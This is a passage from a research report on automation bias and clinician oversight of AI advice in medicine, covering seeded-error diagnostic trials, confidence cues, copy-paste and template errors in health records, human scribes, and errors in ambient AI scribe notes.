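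The Copenhagen dispatchers were in a better position because they dealt with every call themselves, whether or not the model raised an alert. NHS 111 lies in between, because its clinicians see some reassuring outcomes. The clinicians often disagree with these outcomes, and in the 2023 comparison by Sexton and colleagues they upgraded 63% of the calls that the first step had set at "self-care". There were only about 1,000 such calls, and they had presumably reached a clinician because something seemed doubtful, so the figure can't be applied to callers whom nobody rang back.

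A study from the pandemic gives a rough idea of how often patients reassured by telephone triage later become seriously ill. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 patients who had contacted NHS 111. Of those who received self-care advice or a non-urgent assessment, 98.7% avoided death and organ support over the next 30 days. But of the 1,200 patients in the study who died or needed organ support, 310 had been in this group. Many of them may have been only mildly ill when they called. If so, the advice was reasonable at the time, and what mattered was whether they knew when to call again.

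When no clinician reviews the advice, only the patient can reject it, and many do. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, examined 3.6 million calls and found that 11% of patients went to an emergency department after NHS 111 had advised self-care or primary care. Some of these visits were unnecessary, but others were justified. A service that relies on patients to catch wrong advice should at least tell each of them which symptoms would mean the advice is wrong, as Sexton and colleagues recommend for telephone triage.

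Reviewing only urgent requests can also distort later versions of the software. In Sweden, a medical team updates the triage system using feedback from staff, according to *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*. Staff receive a report on every patient, so they can point out ratings that are too low as well as too high. If they saw only the urgent cases, nearly all their complaints would be about false alarms, and the developers would have a strong reason to make the software flag fewer patients.

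## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice on purpose

Researchers had to infer how often NHS 111's clinicians had rated a call too low from what happened later at the hospital. An experiment avoids much of that guesswork. Researchers choose cases with a known answer, put mistakes called seeded errors into some of the advice, and watch what clinicians do with it. Because they know where every error is, they can count how many get past the reviewer.

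The method works for most kinds of output, including AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, but the largest body of evidence concerns diagnosis.

### What each comparison can show

Suppose that doctors score 75 out of 100 on a case when working alone, 85 with correct advice and 65 with wrong advice. A trial that compares wrong advice with no advice would show a 10-point loss, which is the harm from the wrong advice. A trial that compares wrong advice with correct advice would show a 20-point gap, but half of that gap is the benefit of correct advice.

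Such a gap can appear even if the wrong advice does no harm. On a harder case, doctors might score 60 without advice and 85 with correct advice. If doctors given wrong advice always reject it and use their own judgement, they still score 60, which is 25 points less than the group given correct advice.

Researchers can also ask each doctor for an answer before and after showing the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes an earlier proposal to measure the bias by counting how often people abandon a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice. This lets researchers attribute each change of answer to the advice. However, a doctor who has already given an answer may resist the advice more than one who sees it first, which is the usual order on a ward.

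### The Lahore trial of AI-trained physicians

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences deliberately put errors in the advice of a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. The team ran the trial in Pakistan between 20 June and 15 August 2025 and reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

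In one trial, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in written vignettes. They could use conventional resources and, for each patient, open a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The 22 physicians in the control arm got the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registry listing, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but a trained doctor should be able to identify them.

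Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely and up to three next steps. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which study arm they came from. The most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points and each of the other items at most one, so the total depended heavily on that one answer. Under an earlier registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), it would have earned only two points.

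| | No inserted errors | Errors in three of six vignettes | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three vignettes for which both arms saw the same unaltered advice. If the whole loss fell on the other three, it averaged about 28 points per vignette. Scores also varied more in the arm with errors, as we would expect if some physicians caught an error and kept most of their points while others accepted it and lost them.

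Participants did not have to read the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each arm consulted ChatGPT. The others could hardly have been misled by recommendations they never opened, so the loss among physicians who read the wrong advice was presumably larger than the average.

Every physician in the trial had 20 hours of AI training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but physicians without it might have done worse.

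### Whether the machine was to blame

In a critique of the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it demonstrates a known effect, that inaccurate information misleads doctors whatever its source. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial had no arm in which physicians read the same wrong text under a colleague's name, so we can't tell whether they checked less because the advice came from ChatGPT.

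The objection is sound about what to call the effect, but it should do little to reassure a hospital that relies on physicians to catch the software's errors, because the physicians missed many of them. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, warnings about AI might help. If any fluent and plausible account of a case can mislead them, they need evidence from outside the text, such as another test or a second look at the patient.

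Another difficulty is that both arms received AI advice, so the 14-point gap is between wrong advice and right advice. Some of the gap may come from GPT-4o helping the control arm. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources, and found that access to the model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. If the same were true in Lahore, nearly all of the gap would be harm from the wrong advice.

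But the Lahore physicians, unlike Goh's, had had AI training, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more after such training. The control arm's 84.9% could therefore be well above what these physicians would have scored alone. The wrong advice probably did some harm, but we can't tell from the trial how much.

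### Biased models, with and without explanations

An earlier American study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), included the missing comparison. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

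The clinicians judged two vignettes without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and six with a model's ratings. Three of those six showed ratings from a standard model, and the other three showed ratings from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

Half of the clinicians also saw each rating explained by a heatmap that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

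| | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians therefore did worse with biased ratings than with no ratings. Without heatmaps, the gap between right and wrong advice was 14.2 points, almost the same as in Lahore. Here we can separate harm from lost help, and four fifths of the gap was harm. The split may differ for another task and another kind of software, but this result makes it less plausible that the Lahore gap was only lost help.

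The heatmaps should have exposed the bias in the model that relied on age, because they marked areas of low bone density, which is common in people over 80 but irrelevant to pneumonia, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who saw a highlighted collarbone had to realise that the model was looking at bone rather than signs of infection, and that its rating was therefore worthless. Few seem to have done so. Accuracy with the biased model was 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible.

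Heatmaps do not seem to add much when the software is right either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap also showed which parts of the image mattered. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

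These results are relevant to the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, which assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is bad. Software that analyses X-rays can't qualify for the exemption, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study could see the basis on the screen and mostly did not notice. A written explanation might work better than a heatmap, since a sentence such as "rated as pneumonia because of age" would be hard to misread, but a biased model can't be relied on to produce that sentence.

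### Mammograms read by novices and experts

The clinicians in Jabbour's study were generalists reading X-rays. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), tested whether specialists were harder to mislead. In the study, 27 radiologists of differing experience each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

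| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate, shown in the last column, more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced readers corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. A hospital that tested the system only on cases where it was right would therefore not have found that its junior staff caught fewer errors.

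Readers also replaced about a fifth of the correct suggestions with wrong answers. Inexperienced readers corrected 19.8% of wrong suggestions and changed 20.3% of correct ones, so they were about as likely to make a suggestion worse as to fix it. They may have rejected more than 19.8% of the wrong suggestions, because a reader could replace one wrong category with another. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean calling healthy women back for more tests.

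Like the Lahore trial, this one compares right advice with wrong advice. No group read the mammograms unaided, so novices might have misjudged some of the 12 even without the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits the study with strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures to practice, because the AI system did not exist.

In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had 10 readers interpret 60 mammography cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had assembled a set of cases with many of the tool's own errors, and it had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions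 influence reader performance on mammography*.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that when the AI was on, readers' gaze paused slightly less often on these images (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). Such small differences would hardly explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. It seems more likely that they saw the lesions but judged them harmless because the tool had not marked them.

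The tool did not mislead readers in the same way when it made the opposite error, marking a healthy breast. Their specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. Chen and colleagues infer that readers can dismiss false marks, and they advise makers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers. But all the readers worked alone first and with AI second, so they may simply have become less willing to recall patients by the second round, which would also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. Having half the readers start with the AI would have helped separate the two explanations.

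### A traffic light for doubtful advice

If explanations don't expose errors, a cue showing how far to trust each recommendation might. Thomas Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that systems show radiologists the probability of each output. The Lahore team has since tested a more elaborate version.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians into two arms. Both arms read the same six vignettes with the same optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One arm also saw two cues, which the preprint calls a behavioural nudge. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark questions, meant to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the particular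 recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

Three language models produced the rating, according to the trial's listing on ClinicalTrials.Veeva:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each state how confident they are in the recommendation, and the software averages the three figures.
2. If the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, the light is red.
3. If the average is above that accuracy but below 100%, the light is orange.
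4. If all three models are 100% confident, the light is green, and a standard safety warning stays on the screen.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. If three models have certainty ratings of 100%, 100% and 95%, the average is 98.3% and the light is orange. If the lowest rating is 60% instead, the average is 86.7% and the light is red. The light is green only when all three ratings are 100%, so one lower rating can trigger a warning.

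Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to large. The trial tested the two cues together, so either the benchmark figure or the light alone might have produced the whole gain. The trial also had no arm without AI, so physicians with both the advice and the cues might still have done worse than physicians working without AI.

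### What happens when the light is wrong

The light can wrongly show red for sound advice, which may lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. It can also show green, or only orange, for a serious error. The team planned to compare the effect of the cues across colours, but the abstract gives a single average for all six vignettes. The trial has shown that the light helps on average, with a gain of 7.6 points. That average could combine a large gain where the light was right with a loss where it was wrong, so the effect of a misleading light on doctors is still unknown from this trial.

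Seeded errors probably make the light look better than it would in a clinic. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the rating models were checking mistakes none of them had made. In ordinary use, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and GPT-5.1 is also one of the three raters. It may well be confident in a diagnosis it has just produced. The other two models come from different companies but were trained on much of the same medical literature, so they could make the same mistake.

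Researchers would have to seed errors in the light as well as in the advice to test this properly. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a comparable test, in which researchers shuffled the explanations for the software's suggested insulin doses in 10 cases and showed them to clinicians without saying that they were false.

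The closest evidence on misleading cues comes from a study of citations, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built CORA, a program that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and a textbook as its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each passage supported it, and could revise their own answer. CORA's wrong answers were its own errors, not ones the researchers had planted.

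CORA improved accuracy overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers only the decisions where either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
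| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians resisted nearly all of CORA's wrong answers when the sources looked weak, but about two thirds of them gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Citations, like the traffic light, are meant to help physicians judge when to trust the advice, and these physicians did use them that way. They were misled when a passage covered the right disease or drug but didn't contain the fact needed to answer the question.

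The figures for wrong answers rest on 48 decisions, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already leaning towards accepting it may have been more likely to think the passage supported it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is observational, and propose experiments that vary citation quality and answer correctness separately. Until someone runs them, it is reasonable to expect a green light over a wrong diagnosis to do more harm than no light.

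### From vignettes to patients

Half of the recommendations in one Lahore arm contained errors, as did three of the eight vignettes that Jabbour's clinicians read with or without AI. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the 40 cases after the first set did. No hospital would knowingly buy software that was wrong this often. If an error lowers a score by 28 points, as the rough calculation for Lahore suggests, then software that is wrong in one case out of 20 would lower the average score by 1.4 points compared with software that is always right. The 14-point figure reflects the trial's mixture of cases and can't be used to predict the effect in a clinic.

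The share of errors that clinicians catch may carry over to practice better than the average does, though it too could change when errors are rare. A doctor who has spotted two mistakes in an hour will probably read the next recommendation with more suspicion than one who has seen none for a month.

The experiments probably also underestimate clinicians' errors, because they allowed more time than clinicians usually have. The Lahore physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each vignette, with no patients waiting and no phone calls. In an editorial on Jabbour's study, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues wrote that the usual time pressures would probably compound such errors. That is plausible, although *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that experiments on time pressure and automation bias have had conflicting results.

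Because they involve no real patient, these experiments could overstate or understate how often wrong advice misleads doctors. A doctor reading a vignette has nothing else to consult if the text fits the wrong diagnosis fairly well. A doctor on a ward can press on the patient's abdomen, ask another question or see the next morning that the treatment isn't working. Such checks would have exposed some of the errors that misled doctors in Lahore.

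A vignette gives the doctor the relevant findings, already collected by someone who knew the answer. In a real consultation, wrong advice can arrive while the doctor is still deciding what to ask. A doctor who accepts an early suggestion of acid reflux may never ask whether the pain comes on when the patient climbs stairs, and so miss evidence of a heart problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* notes that most randomised studies of language models have used static vignettes or structured tasks. Its own trial gave physicians support during spoken consultations, while they were still questioning a simulated patient, which is a better setting for testing whether advice changes the questions they ask.

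Participants in these experiments also could not hurt a patient or be sued over a wrong answer, whereas clinicians in practice are answerable for what they sign off. Dratsch told RSNA that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias, which is the best argument that clinicians at work would do better than these results suggest. A trial could test the effect of accountability by telling half the participants that they will have to defend their answers to a senior colleague.

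However, the experiments required more of reviewers than most software does. A doctor can sign a drafted note without writing anything, but the Lahore physicians had to write down three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and the radiologists had to enter a rating for every image.

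## Copied text, templates and human scribes before AI

For decades before software could draft notes, doctors signed text they had not written. They pasted the previous day's note into the new one, inserted standard paragraphs with a keystroke, and signed what a scribe had typed.

### A heparin plan copied from note to note

Hersh (2007), in *Copy and Paste*, describes a 77-year-old woman with ovarian cancer who came to a teaching hospital with diarrhea and dehydration. Years earlier she had had a pulmonary embolus, a blood clot in the lungs. One line about preventing another clot passed through her record as follows:

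1. An intern, a doctor in the first year of training, ended the admission note by stating that she would receive heparin injections. Nobody ordered them.
2. The next day a different team took over, and its intern pasted the plan into a new note.
3. The team copied that note on four consecutive days, and a resident and the attending physician cosigned it.
4. The woman went home without having received any heparin.
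5. Two days later she returned, short of breath, with a pulmonary embolus. Only then did staff check the medication record and find that she had never had the drug.

Each new note made the plan look as if somebody had confirmed it that day, although copying did not cause the original mistake and heparin might not have prevented the clot. The copied sentence was medically sensible, so the doctors who signed it could not have found the error without opening the medication record, however carefully they read the note.

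A wrong diagnosis can stay in a patient's record for years. Hirschtick (2012), in *Sloppy and Paste*, describes a 78-year-old man with chest pain whose history listed "PE". An emergency physician took this to mean pulmonary embolus and ordered a scan for clots, but the patient said he had never had a clot. Nearly ten years earlier, "PE" had stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted it under past medical history, and later doctors carried it forward until it reached his official problem list.

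The physician added a correction, but Hirschtick wonders whether it will last, since the embolus appears in the record many times and the correction only once. Copied text once misled Hirschtick himself. According to American Medical News (2013), he told a comatose patient's family that the surgery had been two days earlier, because the note had read "post-op day No. 2" for five and a half weeks.

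Hirschtick argues that a handwritten signature meant the author took responsibility for everything in the note, while a mouse click seems to mean only that the old text was pasted accurately. Medicare's rules do not distinguish between the two.

### How much of a note is new

Epic's record software logs whether each character in a signed note was typed, pasted or imported from a template or another part of the record. Clinicians can display the log, but the software hides it by default, according to Healthcare IT News' *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows*. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the log to analyse 23,630 notes from eight months of 2016. The American Medical Association's *Copy, paste, repeat* gives the published results. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) does the same analysis for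 notes from an intensive care unit at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) from 2017 to 2022.

| | Typed or dictated | Copied | Imported or templated |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, general medicine | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| OHSU intensive care, residents | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| OHSU intensive care, attending physicians | 26% | 17% | 57% |

*How Original*, the UCSF team's conference abstract, gives slightly different figures: 50% copied and 33% imported. A low share of typed text is not a fault in itself, because imported lab results are probably more accurate than results a tired resident types in.

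*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured duplicated text in all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program moved through each note one word at a time and checked whether each run of 10 words had already appeared in that patient's record. If it had, all 10 words counted as duplicated.

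By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. About 54% of the duplicated text came from the same author and 46% from someone else. The method misses paraphrases and some lightly edited copies. If a doctor pastes a 15-word sentence and changes the eighth word, only seven matching words remain on either side, and none of the sentence counts as duplicated. Shared templates inflate the figure, because two doctors who use the same one appear to have copied from each other.

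The duplicated share rose from 33.0% of the text in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise may come from the method. The collection began in January 2015, so if the program searched only those notes, a note from that spring had few earlier ones to match. The OHSU figures, which come from Epic's log and do not have this problem, also show an increase, from 42% to 56% of residents' text between 2017 and 2022.

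Steinkamp and colleagues consider copying a rational response to software that requires a new document for every visit and every author. A doctor who wants the important facts in one place has to paste them there, so banning copying would leave those facts scattered across hundreds of notes. But copying gives the next reader more to read. At the median record length, a doctor who sees 10 patients in a day would have about 85 single-spaced pages to review, and about half of that text would be repeated.

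### Errors in the copied text

Grattan and colleagues also checked the copied parts of 173 resident notes against drug records, scan reports and signed orders. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. In 18 notes, the entire physical examination came from another author.

The total may overstate the number of errors. Most of them (320) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention, and some of the missing facts may have been in the typed and templated text, which the reviewer had hidden. The other 201 errors, a little more than one per note, were false or out-of-date statements. Only out-of-date statements became more common as the copied share of a note rose. The study did not check typed text for comparison, so it can't show that copying produces more errors than typing.

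Few of these errors seem to lead to serious harm. The Joint Commission's *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* cites a study in which 2.6% of the missed diagnoses that led patients to seek unplanned care were attributed to copying. In CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk*, a claims manager at the company, which insures Harvard's medical institutions, says that copying is rarely a factor in malpractice cases, but that cases involving it end in payment more often. Both sources cover only harm that somebody traced to the copied text.

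### Templates that record examinations nobody did

A template inserts a standard passage, such as a full set of normal examination findings, when the doctor types a short command. The doctor is supposed to correct the entries for anything abnormal and delete those for anything she did not examine. If she changes nothing, the note describes a complete and normal examination.

To find out how often this happens, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, had observers shadow nine residents in two emergency departments. The residents thought they had agreed to a study of how they used their time. Observers ticked off each part of the physical examination on a checklist, and audio recordings captured the questions about symptoms. The researchers compared this evidence with 180 patients' final notes, each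 signed by the resident and an attending physician.

Doctors group symptoms by body system, such as the heart or the skin. The typical note recorded questions about 14 systems, but the typical recording contained questions about five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems listed in the notes. In more than half of the notes, the resident used a catch-all statement that all other systems were negative. Without those statements, the recordings confirmed 54.2%. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the examinations they should have been able to see.

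Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a quick examination, and the attending physician may have examined some patients when no observer was present. These gaps would hardly explain the pattern of unconfirmed entries, though. The residents mostly did the examinations relevant to the patient's complaint and recorded others they had not done. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm only 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that part of the body, but 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat.

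Federal billing rules encouraged this. Medicare's 1995 and 1997 guidelines based payment partly on how many body systems the doctor had asked about and examined, so a template could raise a bill by adding systems unrelated to the complaint. Revisions in 2021 and 2023 count only what is relevant to the patient, according to PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*. Doctors in one large record system have since spent somewhat less time on documentation, but their notes have kept getting longer. Habit may be part of the reason. Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure mattered, and the residents' notes were about equally accurate at both.

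Copied text can hide a serious change in a patient's condition. PSNet describes a 38-year-old man in hospital after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes repeated that he "moves all extremities", a phrase carried over automatically from an earlier note. On day 9, a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs and that the team knew. He did not have another scan until day 13. It showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord. Six months later, he was still almost completely paralysed below the neck.

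### Who writes and who signs when there is a scribe

A human scribe types the note while the doctor talks to the patient. The scribe may be an unlicensed assistant or a nurse. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, neither supports nor prohibits the practice. Its *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes* (2018) calls for a job description, training in medical terminology and billing, and a policy that may cover how the doctor reviews entries. Scribes may enter orders at a doctor's direction, but a scribe without authority to submit them should leave them pending until a qualified person verifies them. When the Joint Commission studied the practice, it identified four potential problems: unqualified staff, unclear responsibilities, scribes who used the doctor's log-in, and doctors who did not verify the scribe's entries.

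Rules on scribes' signatures have loosened. California Healthline's *Joint Commission Releases Guide for Scribe Data Entry* reports that an earlier Joint Commission guide for small rural hospitals told scribes to sign and date their entries before the practitioner authenticated them. In 2017, Medicare told its auditors not to deny claims for lack of a scribe's signature (Kyles, 2017, *CMS to MACs, CERT, SMRCs & ZPICs*). The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Scribe FAQ* quotes a Medicare fact sheet stating that nobody needs to document who transcribed the entry. A later reader may therefore be unable to tell a scribed note from one the doctor typed.

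Medicare accepts a doctor's signature on a scribed note without a separate statement that she has read it. If the signature is missing or illegible, she can use the sample attestation in CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024). In it, she attests that the entry reflects "notations that I made", wording that fits poorly when someone else typed the note. The same document's rule on rubber stamps does mention review. A doctor whose disability prevents signing by hand may use a stamp, and by stamping a document she certifies that she has reviewed it.

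### Whether the signer corrects the text

Little research has measured how scribes affect safety, and PSNet's *Medical Scribes and Patient Safety* describes the data as absent. Berdahl and colleagues offer a rough comparison between two hospitals, one that used scribes for nearly every patient and one that used none. Scribes did not visibly improve the record. Examination entries were about equally accurate with scribes (53.6%) and without them (52.8%), and entries about symptoms were slightly less accurate with scribes (36.7%) than without them (40.1%). The study was too small to detect modest differences.

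The quality of a note depends heavily on who writes it. In *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, interns wrote the notes while other clinicians led the round. The accuracy of individual interns ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, and the leader's seniority made no significant difference.

Dictated notes give better evidence about the signing step. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* counted errors after software turned the doctor's speech into text, after a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and after the doctor signed it. The clinical errors in the table involve information such as drugs, diagnoses and test results.

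| | Software | Transcriptionist | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 discharge summaries, all errors | 3,892 | 195 | 163 |
| 75 discharge summaries, clinical errors | 578 | 62 | 49 |
| 83 office notes, all errors | 2,513 | 128 | 53 |
| 83 office notes, clinical errors | 347 | 20 | 9 |

Transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors. Between their version and the one the doctors signed, clinical errors fell by about half in office notes but only by a fifth in discharge summaries. In the summaries, medication errors fell from 14 to 6, while the 9 errors about diagnoses and the 14 about physical examinations did not decrease. These are net changes, so a doctor may have fixed one error and introduced another. Even so, the doctors had dictated the text themselves and should have known what it was meant to say. The transcriptionists could check the text against the recording, and correcting it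 was their whole job, which made them much like the pharmacists and remote nurses who screen alerts.

### Mistakes that patients find

Patients can check a note against their own memory of the visit. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their notes online (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, 2020). Of 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake, not counting spelling errors. About 42% of those called the mistake somewhat or very serious.

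Bell and colleagues classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes, and the most common kind (27.5%) concerned diagnoses. One patient's early breast cancer, ductal carcinoma in situ, was recorded as "disseminated cancer", and another physician sent condolences. Another woman said that a clinician had advised her to end a pregnancy as unviable because the sac measured 25 mm, but the ultrasound report gave 2.5 mm. In 24 cases, patients described mistakes about the physical examination, including records of examinations that they said never took place, which matches what Berdahl's observers saw.

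Nobody checked these reports against the records, and only 21.7% of the patients invited responded. People who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond. In a later survey, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors. Neither figure is an error rate per note. In Bell's survey, the share of patients who reported a mistake rose from 9.9% among those who had read one note to 27% among those who had read four or more.

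This check is also uneven. Patients with a master's degree or doctorate reported mistakes about twice as often as those who had not gone beyond high school (25.6% versus 12.0%), though their notes are unlikely to have contained twice as many. Some patients who reported an error had it fixed quickly, but others spent months trying or never received a reply.

### What is different about an AI draft

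Much the same signing rules apply to AI drafts as to scribes' notes, and clinicians may sign either without reading closely for similar reasons. The text is long and usually looks plausible, and the evidence that would expose an error is elsewhere. Patients can check an AI-drafted note as they would any other. If the software also draws on earlier notes, it can repeat an old copied error in new words, which a search for matching 10-word sequences would not find.

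Copied text and AI-generated drafts differ mainly in where a false statement can come from. Somebody wrote the copied sentence, so an investigator can trace it back, as the emergency physician did with "PE", but a generated draft can state something that nobody said or wrote. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 44% of those who already used ambient AI reported finding errors of some kind in 10% to 30% of the documentation.

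Templates also filled records with events that never happened, but they used the same stock phrases each time, so experienced readers could learn to distrust a perfect 14-system review. An invented detail in an AI draft, by contrast, is worded to fit the particular patient. An ambient scribe that wrote down only what it heard would not pad the note with an ear examination that never happened, but it would also leave out a real examination that the doctor carried out in silence.

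A human scribe who misses a word can ask the doctor to repeat it, and the doctor can later ask the scribe where a sentence came from. With an AI draft, the doctor can instead compare the sentence with the recording or transcript of the visit. That would be a better check than was available for most copied text, provided the hospital keeps the recording and somebody has time to consult it. Without that check, only people who were in the room can recognise an invented sentence.

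## Errors in AI scribe notes and whether clinicians catch them

An ambient scribe converts a recorded consultation to text, identifies who said what and generates a draft note. Errors can enter at any step, from the recording to the doctor's edits.

### How errors get into a note

A scribe's recording contains only what somebody said aloud and the microphone picked up. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, a preprint, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. None involved real patients. Some were recordings of clinicians with actors, and the researchers wrote others. In one consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another, the patient's name was inaudible and the draft gave it as "Gemzar",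 a brand of chemotherapy drug.

AI scribes also record an interpreter's mistakes and can copy them into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreter errors, and the scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into their notes. Of the 10 errors in translating the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all 10. The doctor is unlikely to notice these errors because she heard the same wrong translation.

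Other errors come from turning speech into text. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic where the software transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as "plantenzorg" (plant care). That mistake is easy to spot, but a plausible substitution is more dangerous. For example, Fox and colleagues found a case in which a prescription for Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

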